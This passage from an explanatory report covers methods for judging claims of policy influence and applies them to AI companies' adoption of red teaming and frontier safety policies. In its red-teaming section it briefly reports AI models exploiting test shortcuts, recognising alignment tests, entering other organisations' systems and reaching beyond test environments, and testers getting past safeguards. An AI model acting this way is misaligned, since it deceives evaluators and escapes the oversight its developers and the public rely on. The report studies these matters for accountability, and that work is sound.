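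The Amman claim at first seemed to fail this test, because IIED published the toolkit a month after the municipality published its strategy. The evaluators then learned that the researchers had worked from a draft of the toolkit, so they replaced the claim about the published version with one about the draft. This was legitimate because the new claim had to pass its own tests. Without that requirement, an evaluator could avoid rejecting any claim by rewriting it each time it failed.

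A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. Passing the test strongly supports the claim, but failing it weakens the claim only slightly, because most real influence leaves no such trace. In Amman, the evaluators found about 650 words of the recommendations brief in the municipality's strategy, apparently copied almost in full. An earlier draft of the strategy did not contain them, and the evaluators could think of no other document that might have been the source of both texts. If the municipality had put the same ideas in its own words, there would have been no copied passage to find.

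Befani reports that people in her workshops tended to confuse the two tests. The difference lies in which result is informative:

| Test | If the evidence is there | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | The claim survives, a little stronger | The claim fails |
| Smoking-gun test | The claim gains strong support | The claim is a little weaker |

Some evidence would confirm the claim if present and refute it if absent, but BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have any. Much of the evidence they do have would only weakly support the claim if present and only weakly count against it if absent, which process tracers call a straw in the wind.

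The same document can be strong evidence for one claim and weaker evidence for another. In Uganda, tourists pay for permits to see mountain gorillas, and the national wildlife authority raised the share that goes to local people from $5 to $10. A conservation network said it had influenced the decision. Its chairman had written to the authority asking for exactly that increase. Befani treats the letter as a smoking gun for the claim that the network asked for the increase, but as only close to one for the claim that asking changed the decision, because the authority could already have been planning it. She therefore also specified that written evidence of the authority's board considering a similar change before the lobbying began would support this rival explanation.

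Hoop tests are an easy way to eliminate rival explanations. In a study of a sudden fall in deforestation in part of the Brazilian Amazon, Frederico Brandão and Befani credited three government and industry measures. They also tested three other causes. If falling beef prices had slowed the clearing of forest for cattle, prices and deforestation should have risen and fallen together, but the data for 2005 to 2019 showed the opposite. They also found no significant correlation between deforestation and temperature or rainfall. Failing to find a correlation in 15 years of data is not conclusive, but readers at least know which alternatives the evaluators considered and why they rejected them.

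### Putting numbers on the evidence

The labels no longer help when the evidence conflicts. Befani imagines a claim that passes a smoking-gun test but fails a hoop test. With one reasonable set of probabilities, the two results cancel out and the claim is as likely as not to be true. With slightly different probabilities that fit the same two labels, the claim is only 13 per cent likely.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such evidence. The evaluator estimates how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, then how probable it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The rule is simplest when the chance that the claim is true is written as odds, so that 30 per cent becomes 3 to 7:

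> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In this invented case, a research group says that its paper shaped an AI company's safety rule. Before looking at any evidence, the evaluator gives the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true, because many groups publish papers and few companies act on them.

The evaluator then finds that the rule cites the paper. If the paper had shaped the rule, the company would probably have cited it, say with probability 0.6. But companies also add citations to make a finished rule look well researched, so the probability of a citation is 0.2 even if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, which raises the odds that the claim is true from 3:7 to 9:7, or a probability of about 56 per cent.

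Next, someone who drafted the rule confirms that the paper influenced it. How much this adds depends on how the evaluator found the drafter.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 30% |
| The rule cites the paper | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 56% |
| Citation, plus a drafter the evaluator found independently | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 93% |
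| Citation, plus a drafter the research group nominated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 72% |

(In the last two rows, the probabilities and the ratio are for the drafter's statement alone.)

One evaluator asks a drafter nominated by the research group, another finds a drafter independently, and both drafters confirm the claim. Even if the claim is true, each drafter has only an even chance of confirming it, since drafters forget or have signed confidentiality agreements. But a research group will probably nominate a drafter who likes its work, and a friendly drafter is more likely to confirm a false claim. The chance that the claim is false is therefore 28 per cent for the evaluator who accepted the nomination, compared with 7 per cent for the one who searched independently. The low number of disputes in Oxfam Novib's harvest is weaker evidence for the same reason, because grantees nominated the informants.

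If the drafter whom the evaluator had found independently did not confirm the claim, its chance of being true would fall only from 56 per cent to about 40 per cent, because true claims often go unconfirmed too.

#### The independence assumption

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the claim is true. In the invented case, the citation must not change how likely the drafter is to confirm the influence, either if the paper shaped the rule or if it did not.

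This could easily be wrong. Suppose the paper had no influence and the drafter cited it only for show. The drafter then has a reason to tell an evaluator that the paper did have influence. If this raises the chance of a false confirmation from 0.05 to 0.15, the final figure drops from 93 to 81 per cent.

Befani adds that pieces of evidence may be independent of each other if a claim is true but dependent if it is false. For example, staff whose programme failed have more reason to agree on a story beforehand than staff who can each describe a success they saw. To account for this dependence, she suggests treating a bundle of related evidence as one piece, reducing the weight of pieces that overlap, or estimating the probability of each piece given the evidence already found.

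In the Ugandan case, Befani reached 99.4 per cent confidence that the network had contributed to the decision, assuming that four pieces of evidence were independent. Two of these were the chairman's letter and the minutes of a board meeting at which a member of the network, who also belonged to the wildlife authority, argued for the increase. A network that had just written such a letter would naturally have its member raise the matter, whether or not the board paid attention. Befani put at 0.05 the chance of finding such minutes if the network had no real influence. If the letter raises that chance to 0.5, confidence falls to about 94 per cent, and the chance that the claim is wrong grows more than ninefold.

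### Are the inputs just guesses?

Nobody knows the probabilities used in this test. A doctor can look up how often a blood test gives a false alarm, but no register records which company rules a paper influenced. The evaluator has to invent the numbers, and the arithmetic may make them look more reliable than they are.

Befani accepts that most of the inputs are matters of judgement, but argues that evaluators who write them down have to justify guesses they would leave unstated if they only called the evidence "strong". If the research group thinks that 0.2 is too high for a decorative citation, it can say why, and both sides can see how much the answer would change. Evaluators who dislike single figures can use ranges. Befani translates phrases such as "high confidence" into probability ranges and carries both ends through the calculation. For disagreements within a team, she points to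 established procedures for collecting expert judgements, though at the time of writing she had not fully tested her preferred one in evaluations.

An experiment that Befani describes also suggests that people are bad at combining evidence without a formula. People drew balls at random from a bag containing either mostly red or mostly blue balls, putting each ball back before drawing the next. After drawing eight red balls and four blue ones, they put the chance that the bag was mostly red at 70 per cent on average, when the right answer was 97 per cent. The experiment supports using a formula, but it doesn't show how to estimate the probabilities that go into it, since the experimenters knew what was in the bags.

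A practical check is to change the inputs and see which conclusions survive. In the invented case, readers might reasonably disagree about the starting point:

| Starting chance | Citation and independently found drafter | Citation and nominated drafter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 40% |
| 30% | 93% | 72% |
| 50% | 97% | 86% |

Even a sceptic who starts at 10 per cent ends up thinking the claim is probably true if the drafter was found independently, but still thinks it is probably false if the drafter was nominated. Befani suggests starting at 50 per cent when the evaluator wants the conclusion to depend only on the evidence. In a field where many groups claim influence over the same few decisions, that starting point is more generous to the claimant than it sounds.

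The Amman case shows how much can depend on one guess. The evaluators put the chance of finding the copied passage at one in a hundred if the brief had influenced the strategy and one in 100,000 if it had not, which gave them 99.9 per cent confidence. Two people will practically never write the same 650 words by chance, but both texts might have drawn on an older document that the evaluators did not know about. If the chance of that was one in a thousand, the figure falls to 91 per cent. The least certain claim was that the researchers had used their toolkit-based questions in the study. The best evidence for it was that somebody had last opened the files shortly before the fieldwork began, which raised confidence only to 79 per cent. A chain of claims cannot be more certain than its least certain claim, so the claim that IIED's toolkit reached the strategy by this route was at most 79 per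 cent likely, however much text the municipality had copied.

Bias can enter through the guesses as well. IIED had an interest in the Amman result, and Befani had evaluated the case with Stefano D'Errico of IIED. She warns that evaluators tend to forget rival causes, such as a similar paper by another organisation, or to investigate a company's contacts with one think tank but not with others. Evaluators who do either underestimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. She advises readers to be suspicious when the people who commissioned an evaluation want the claim to be true and the evaluator has chosen low probabilities.

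Another option is to argue the case as lawyers would, without numbers. *How we think about charity evaluation*, by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, describes this approach for causes where little can be measured. One researcher builds the best case for a grant, and others try to refute it. The method requires a real opponent, which is useful when the evaluator and the claimant are on friendly terms.

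### Whose word counts

Testimony is often the only evidence about what happened inside a company or a ministry. Founders Pledge's guidance on evaluating policy organisations ranks witnesses by what they know and what they stand to gain, from the most to the least useful:

1. well-informed people with a reason to play down the organisation's role, such as a rival group;
2. well-informed people with no reason to mislead, such as officials or politicians who took part in the decision;
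3. well-informed people with a reason to exaggerate, such as the organisation's campaign partners;
4. people who know less about what the organisation did.

Likelihood ratios explain the order. Suppose a rival group would admit the organisation's influence three times in ten if it was real, and once in a hundred if it was not. An admission would then multiply the odds that the influence was real by 30. A campaign partner might confirm the influence nine times in ten if it was real and six times in ten if it was not, so a confirmation would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The partner's confirmation is weaker evidence because the partner would probably give it even if the influence was not real. A rival's silence is only weak evidence against the influence, since it would multiply the odds by about 0.7.

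The ranking is a good guide as long as the evaluator looks at each witness's incentives rather than their job title. Officials sometimes do have a motive. In the Brazilian study, the environment ministry praised its own enforcement campaign as the first of its kind, and Befani gave the statement little weight because the ministry would have wanted the credit. An official may leave out outside groups for the same reason, or may flatter a group whose support the ministry will need. A company's head of safety might credit outside researchers to make the company look open to criticism. The evaluator needs to ask what each witness would have said if the claim were false.

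### When several groups claim the same change

Even perfect evidence about each group's role would not always settle who deserves credit. Sharma Waddington and colleagues used their comparison with pushing a car to explain why the World Bank may have overstated its part in the Philippine tax reform. The comparison also shows why several groups can truthfully claim the same change.

Suppose a car needs three people to move it. If exactly three push, each is necessary, because the car stops when any one lets go, but none is sufficient, because nobody could move it alone. If a fourth person joins in, any one of the four can let go and the car keeps moving. Sharma Waddington and colleagues call the fourth person redundant. But if all four started at the same moment and pushed equally hard, nothing distinguishes the fourth person from the others. Each can truthfully say that they pushed and the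 car moved, and a critic can truthfully reply that it would have moved without them.

Adding up shares of credit gives strange results if a person's credit is the part of the change that would not have happened without them. When three people push a car that takes three to move, each gets 100 per cent of the credit, for a total of 300. If a fourth joins them, each gets nothing and the total is zero, although the car is moving. Founders Pledge defines impact in this way. The definition suits a donor deciding whether to pay for one more pusher, but it doesn't explain how the car came to move, which is what outcome harvesting is meant to find out.

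An evaluator who checks only the groups that pushed for a change will miss other causes. In the invented case of Northmere AI, a customer's request for outside testing may have been enough by itself to produce some rule. If so, the Harbour Testing Institute could claim to have shaped the wording, but not to have caused the rule.

Splitting a change into parts like this often resolves a dispute over credit. One cause may explain why a company adopted a rule at all, another why it did so that spring, and a third why it chose those terms. Causes can also work together and need not be separated. In explaining the fall in deforestation, Brandão and Befani estimated an 86 per cent chance that tougher enforcement, restrictions on farm credit and agreements with slaughterhouses had all worked as intended.

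### Three verdicts for the AI cases

For the five AI cases, numerical probabilities would suggest more precision than public documents alone can support. Each claimed contribution receives one of three verdicts instead:

| Verdict | What it requires | What would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Documented contribution | The work came before the decision, and public evidence from someone other than the claimant would be hard to explain if the claim were false | A law that copies a group's distinctive wording; a company official who explains publicly how a paper changed a policy |
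| Plausible contribution | The work came before the decision, the decision-makers had a way of learning about it, and its content fits what they did, but other causes would explain the evidence about as well | A group that met a company's staff two months before the company adopted a similar rule |
| Unsupported contribution | Nothing public supports the claim except the claimant's own word, or the claim fails a hoop test | A group that lists a new law among its successes without saying what it did |

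A contribution counts as documented only if the evidence is a smoking gun or close to it. A citation alone is not enough, since the company may have added it after making the decision. Similar wording is not enough if both texts could have borrowed from a third. A documented contribution is also substantiated if an independent witness has publicly confirmed the claim. Copied text can be enough to document a contribution without such a witness, but the contribution is then not substantiated, because nobody independent has confirmed how the text got there.

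A plausible contribution has passed only the hoop tests. Many false claims will stop at this level, but so will many true ones, because influence often works through private conversations that leave no public trace.

An unsupported contribution may still be real. A group that advised a company in confidence might have changed the company's policy and be unable to prove it. But if the dates show that the company decided before the group began its work, the claim is wrong as worded, not just unsupported.

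Each verdict applies to a group's contribution, not to the change itself, so two groups can both have a documented contribution to the same law. These verdicts don't establish whether the legislature would have passed the law without either of them.

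## Red teaming before release becomes normal at AI companies

Red teaming means having people or programs deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its failures. Armies and computer security teams practised it long before AI companies did. By 2026, several of the largest AI companies let outside groups and government testers examine new models before release, and many people could reasonably claim some credit for that.

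An organisation that had worked on the issue might tell a harvester that "labs adopted red teaming". The harvester would have to send this back because it is too vague for anyone to show that it is wrong. It doesn't specify a company or a date, and "red teaming" could mean an afternoon of testing by the developer's own staff or several weeks of testing by weapons experts. It also doesn't specify whether the companies tested anything or only promised to. The statement could describe Apple, which signed a public promise to red-team in July 2024 but had published no evidence of doing so by the end of that year. It could equally describe Anthropic, which published a large red teaming study in 2022, before it had promised the White House anything.

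### Separate outcomes

The vague claim covers at least seven changes that a harvester could check one at a time:

| Date | Social actor | What it did | Promise or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI | Had chosen experts red-team its image generator, DALL-E 2 | Practice |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Published a red teaming study of its language models, with the data | Practice |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | Reported that outside experts had tested GPT-4 before release | Practice |
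| July 2023 | Seven companies | Committed to internal and outside red teaming | Promise |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Signed agreements to give US government testers access to models | Promise |
| From August 2025 | OpenAI | Let two outside evaluators read its models' intermediate reasoning | Practice |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Signed testing agreements with the US government | Promise |

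The two red teams of 2022 differed in their testers and their purpose. For Anthropic's study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. Roughly 50 people made about 80 per cent of the 38,961 attempts. The researchers did not know whether the workers had the expertise to judge an answer about weapons or chemistry, and suggested that specialist organisations could do such tests. OpenAI, by contrast, had chosen its DALL-E 2 testers for their expertise. Anthropic's study was also research rather than a test that a product had to pass before launch.

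Outside testing became part of a major release with GPT-4. OpenAI reported that more than 50 experts, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, had tested the model. One group came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Its evaluation team later became METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own.

### One outcome written out

The promise of July 2023 makes a good example because its text is public and its authors wanted it to change what companies do. A harvester working for the White House might describe it like this:

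On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly committed to red-team their major new models, using both their own staff and independent experts. The commitment applied to models more powerful than any then released. The Biden administration secured the companies' commitments and published them in a three-page document. Anthropic and OpenAI had already red-teamed some models, but these were the first major commitments that leading AI companies had made to a government. Earlier work at Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to this outcome. Anthropic's researchers had called for shared standards on red teaming in 2022, and OpenAI had already used outside experts to test GPT-4.

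A substantiator could easily confirm the first paragraph. The account of the contribution is less clear, because readers can't tell from "secured" who proposed the clause on independent experts or whether any company resisted it. If the companies offered to promise only what they were already doing, the White House changed their public position but not their conduct.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only models beyond the industry's frontier. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without red teaming and still meet its commitment. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

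### Who could claim a part in it

White House officials could not truthfully claim to have started red teaming at Anthropic or OpenAI. That claim fails a hoop test because both companies were doing it by 2022. Officials may still have persuaded other companies to start, or made it harder for those two to stop.

There is better evidence for the influence of earlier research. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that their approach most resembled two earlier projects in which crowdworkers had tried to draw offensive replies from chatbots. Following one of these, a Facebook project, they gave workers a short list of topics and otherwise left the instructions open. Researchers usually want to look original, so they have little reason to credit earlier work falsely. The acknowledgement is evidence that earlier research shaped how Anthropic ran its study, but not that it led Anthropic to red-team at all.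 Some of this influence also came from another company's laboratory rather than from academia.

Anthropic's staff may in turn have influenced the White House. Their paper, co-written by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "shared norms, practices, and technical standards" for red teaming. Under the following year's commitments, companies would join a forum for "shared standards and best practices". The paper had also proposed using specialist organisations, and the commitments mentioned independent experts. But such phrases are common in policy documents, and two groups could easily have written them separately. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, far weaker than the 650 copied words in the Amman case.

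AI companies probably modeled red teaming partly on older practices in computer security. The commitments also included offering bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, and software companies had been paying them for years. There is direct evidence of a smaller influence from people who handle abusive content at technology companies. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed several of them and followed their advice on protecting testers from distress, for example by paying some workers for their time instead of setting quotas. This advice affected the testers' working conditions more than the company's reasons for testing.

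Fear of scandal is harder to assess because it can give a company a reason to find its model's faults before the public does, but also a reason to keep them secret. Ganguli and colleagues observed that red teaming data might embarrass the company that released it.

The evidence that incidents matter is better for 2026. On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House that, among other things, asks them to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording to recent disclosures by three of the companies. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models reaching beyond their test environments. The timing and subject of these disclosures are consistent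 with their having prompted the clause, but only someone who helped draft it could confirm that.

Outside evaluators could claim to have changed how companies test their models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* advised evaluators to report how much computation they had let a model use, and used results from the UK government's testing institute to explain why. OpenAI's staff had clearly read the institute's work, but they may have reached the same view from their own tests and cited the institute because it had a good example.

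| Claimed contribution | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier research shaped Anthropic's 2022 study | Documented | Anthropic's researchers described what they had taken from it |
| Anthropic's staff shaped the 2023 commitments | Plausible | The proposals match, but in common policy language |
| The White House obtained the 2023 commitments | Documented | Signatories later published accounts of how they were meeting them |
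| The White House started red teaming at Anthropic and OpenAI | Unsupported, and wrong as worded | Both companies had begun by 2022 |
| The White House increased red teaming at other signatories | Plausible | Some showed evidence of testing by the end of 2024, but nobody had measured it before they signed |
| Computer security practice shaped the 2023 commitments | Plausible | The commitments include a practice borrowed from that field |
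| Outside evaluators changed how OpenAI tests | Plausible | OpenAI cited their results but did not say that they had changed its mind |
| Fear of scandal led companies to promise more testing in 2026 | Plausible | The accord followed several incidents and covers the same problem |

### What companies did after they promised

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

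Red teaming was one of the weaker areas, with an average of 35 per cent. The researchers asked whether a company had shown internal red teaming, outside red teaming, and coverage of every risk that the commitments listed, from biological weapons to bias. Counting their answers by date of signature shows how much the groups differed:

| Signed | Companies | Internal red teaming | Outside red teaming | All listed risks |
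|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| September 2023 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| July 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | **7** | **8** | **2** |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered all the listed risks. Six companies, including Inflection from the original group, showed no red teaming of any kind.

More companies earned credit for outside testing than for internal testing, which is odd because a company is unlikely to invite outsiders to attack its model before its own staff have tried. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI earned credit for outside testing but not for internal testing, and they probably tested internally but published little about it. A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and Wang and colleagues stress that most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything. More than eight companies could therefore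 have used outside red teams by the end of 2024.

The scores may also overstate how well some companies did. The commitments did not specify how much red teaming was enough, so a brief exercise and a thorough one could earn the same point. The researchers looked at each company's flagship model, but the companies had promised to test all major releases within scope, so a company that tested its flagship and skipped the next release would not have lost a point.

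The study's main limitation is that it has no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent across all the commitments, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the gap existed before the companies signed. The researchers recommend that future signatories report what they changed as a result of signing, since otherwise nobody can tell new practices from old ones.

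An earlier check relied on the companies' own answers. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red teaming but less on sharing information. This sounds more favourable than the 35 per cent average for red teaming, but the original seven earned 57 per cent of the available points. Most of the weakness was in the other nine companies, which Heikkilä had not asked and which earned only 19 per cent.

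The accord of September 2026 has the same weakness as the promises of 2023. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. The outside auditor would assess whether the controls work, which could mean attacking the model or only reading the company's records. A harvester could record the signatures as an outcome now, but would have to check later whether each company had appointed an auditor and what the auditor did.

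Another recent announcement gives a harvester even less evidence. On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The framework covers hacking ability and came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the text, the metrics or the starting date. The text was still secret five weeks later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check what companies would have to do under the framework.

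### How long, how deep and how independent

Government testing before release can be quick. AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK body wrote when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes three levels of testing:

- The lightest consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- The middle level adds manual work, perhaps including some expert red teaming, and takes one to two weeks.
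- The most intensive includes full expert red teaming and can take several weeks.

A worrying result at one level prompts testing at the next. So if the automated tests find nothing worrying, a company could truthfully say that the government had tested its model before release, even though nobody had red-teamed it. The institute described these levels as an ideal it had not yet reached, and said tight deadlines before release were a key challenge. It also thought the science was too new for a test to certify that a system is safe.

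In the United States, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the government's testing centre, which is housed at the standards agency, had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That total combines tests done before and after release, so it doesn't show how often the centre could have influenced a launch. But the centre's access can be deep, because developers frequently give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them.

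Even with good access, the result depends on how much effort the testers put in. OpenAI cites a UK test of hacking ability in which the institute raised the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or word fragments. Performance rose by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the 100 million limit. Testers with less time or money would have found the model less capable.

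Scores can also mislead in the other direction. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some of the tests by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

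Apollo could see this only because OpenAI had shared the model's written reasoning, as it has done with Apollo and METR since GPT-5. Sharing that reasoning is a more specific change in practice than "OpenAI uses outside testers". It also shows how much evaluators depend on the company they evaluate. OpenAI decides what they may see, gives them guidance on drawing out a model's best performance, and asks them to run at least one baseline test with its own coding tool. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests. The testers still found a way past the safeguards for all of those requests, so OpenAI's choice of requests did not prevent an unwelcome result.

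Government testers depend less on the companies but have political superiors. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a US testing centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from the news site The Information, which said three senior officials would move there.

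Both stories rely on unnamed sources, though outsiders can see the lack of published reports for themselves. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Either way, a company's statement that the centre tested its model is harder to check now than when the centre published its results.

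### Whom a harvester would have to interview

Public documents establish most of the dates in this case but few of the motives. A real harvest would need at least these people:

- **Researchers who ran the early red teams**, such as Deep Ganguli and Liane Lovitt, who led Anthropic's study. They could explain who first proposed the work and whether anyone at the company had wanted to test before release anyway.
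- **Executives who approve releases.** They could confirm whether a test had ever delayed a model or led the company to change it. This is the best evidence that testing affects decisions.
- **Company lobbyists and White House officials who negotiated the 2023 text.** Early drafts would show which side had proposed independent experts, and whether any company had agreed to more than it was already doing.
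- **Outside testers** at METR, Apollo and the UK and US government bodies. They know when they received each model, which version it was, how long they had, and whether the company limited what they could publish.
- **Safety staff at signatories with no public record of red teaming**, such as IBM and Salesforce. They could say whether the company had failed to test or had only failed to publish.
- **Heads of computer security and major customers.** They could say whether the company would have started testing without any pressure from governments or researchers.

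A lobbyist's admission that the White House had forced a change would be stronger evidence than a former official's claim to have done so, because the official has more to gain from saying so. Outside testers are well informed but may hesitate to criticise a company that can refuse them access to its next model.

The former officials in the Associated Press story withheld their names to protect colleagues who still work at the centre. A harvester who offered the same anonymity could ask for facts that others can check, such as the dates when a tester received a model and the company released it.

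## Companies publish frontier safety policies, then revise them

Testing a model for dangerous abilities achieves little unless the company has decided what to do if it finds one. A developer publishes that decision in advance in a frontier safety policy, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By March 2025 twelve companies had one, and California has since made such policies compulsory for large developers. But Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to publish, have withdrawn or loosened some of their original promises.

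The evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea under the name "responsible scaling policy". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a pathogen, its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and prevent thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If the developer could not prevent the misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent the theft, it would not develop any more models with that ability until it improved its security.

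### How many companies have one

OpenAI followed Anthropic with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies have since made the same promise, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies and has appeared in several editions.

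| Date | Policies | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | Anthropic's policy, the first |
| August 2024 | 3 | Policies that METR studied for its first edition |
| March 2025 | 12 | Companies that METR listed as having published |
| December 2025 | 12 | The same kind of list, nine months later |

The August figure may leave out policies that METR did not study, so the jump to twelve could overstate the growth. The twelve are 60 per cent of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. According to METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Neither number includes developers that never signed.

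The count also depends on what qualifies as a policy. Only nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that require new safeguards. Those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not, and would not count under a strict definition. Seven of the nine also stated conditions under which the company would halt development. A harvester could therefore truthfully report that 60, 45 or 35 per cent of signatories had adopted a policy. METR has an interest in a high number because it claims credit for the concept, but the policies are public, so anyone can check the count.

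### What ARC Evals can claim

METR states that it introduced the concept in 2023. At a conference early that year, ARC Evals described a plan to write good standards before governments became heavily involved, get some friendly companies to sign up, and then ask governments to make the standards mandatory. ARC Evals announced this plan before any company had acted, so it did not invent the aim afterwards to match events.

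Anthropic published its policy a week before METR's post explaining such policies, which is dated 26 September 2023. This does not contradict the claim, because Anthropic had worked from an unpublished version, as happened with the toolkit in Amman. In the first edition of its policy, Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were still developing. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals.

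Anthropic was more explicit in its announcement, thanking ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the framework that "inspired our approach" and calling the group's expertise instrumental in designing its evaluation procedures. ARC Evals' framework was not yet public, so it would have been an odd choice to cite just to make self-written rules look less self-serving. The contribution is documented, and it is substantiated by Anthropic's firsthand knowledge of how it wrote the policy, although the two organisations had worked together and Anthropic had some reason to be generous.

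Anthropic's acknowledgement does not cover everything in the policy. The company arranged its safeguards in AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. METR's list of what a good policy needs has five parts (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability) but does not include such levels. METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language, and acknowledges a debt to many people with similar ideas. A fair description would credit ARC Evals with the general design and some of the testing procedures, while recognising that Anthropic's staff also contributed.

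The evidence is weaker for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September 2023 METR thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within "a few months". OpenAI published its policy within three months. METR's correct forecast does not show that METR caused this, and by then OpenAI could also have copied Anthropic.

### Other explanations

Britain was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and wanted companies to explain their safety practices. Anthropic responded with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which it welcomed the British government's support for frontier safety policies, agreed that they were essential, and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt one. It then wrote, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's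 own belief, and asking whoever drafted the sentence might settle which.

The government published its detailed guidance in October, so the guidance cannot have shaped the September policy. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, later judged Anthropic's policy against that guidance. British officials may still have influenced Anthropic earlier. METR's September post, which METR edited a month later, cites a speech on responsible scaling by the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a press release by a California state senator. The summit may have led Anthropic to publish its policy that autumn, even if the content is due to ARC Evals.

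These two causes also overlap. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about the policies, and its footnote to that sentence lists the speech and the press release. If ARC Evals had already persuaded British officials, the pressure from the summit would partly be a result of ARC Evals' own influence. To check this, a harvester would need the dates of those conversations.

Imitation is another likely cause. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review* relays Anthropic's statement that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its own. That order of events is consistent with imitation, but Anthropic benefits from looking like the leader. An OpenAI employee's admission to copying a competitor would be much stronger evidence.

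Companies may also have hoped that voluntary rules would make laws seem unnecessary. Some readers worried that METR's post would encourage this, and in October 2023 METR revised a paragraph to clarify that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation. A company with this motive would be unlikely to announce it, so public statements in favour of regulation are only weak evidence that a company lacked the motive. If a company's lobbyist wrote a letter citing its policy as a reason to reject a bill, that would be strong evidence of the motive.

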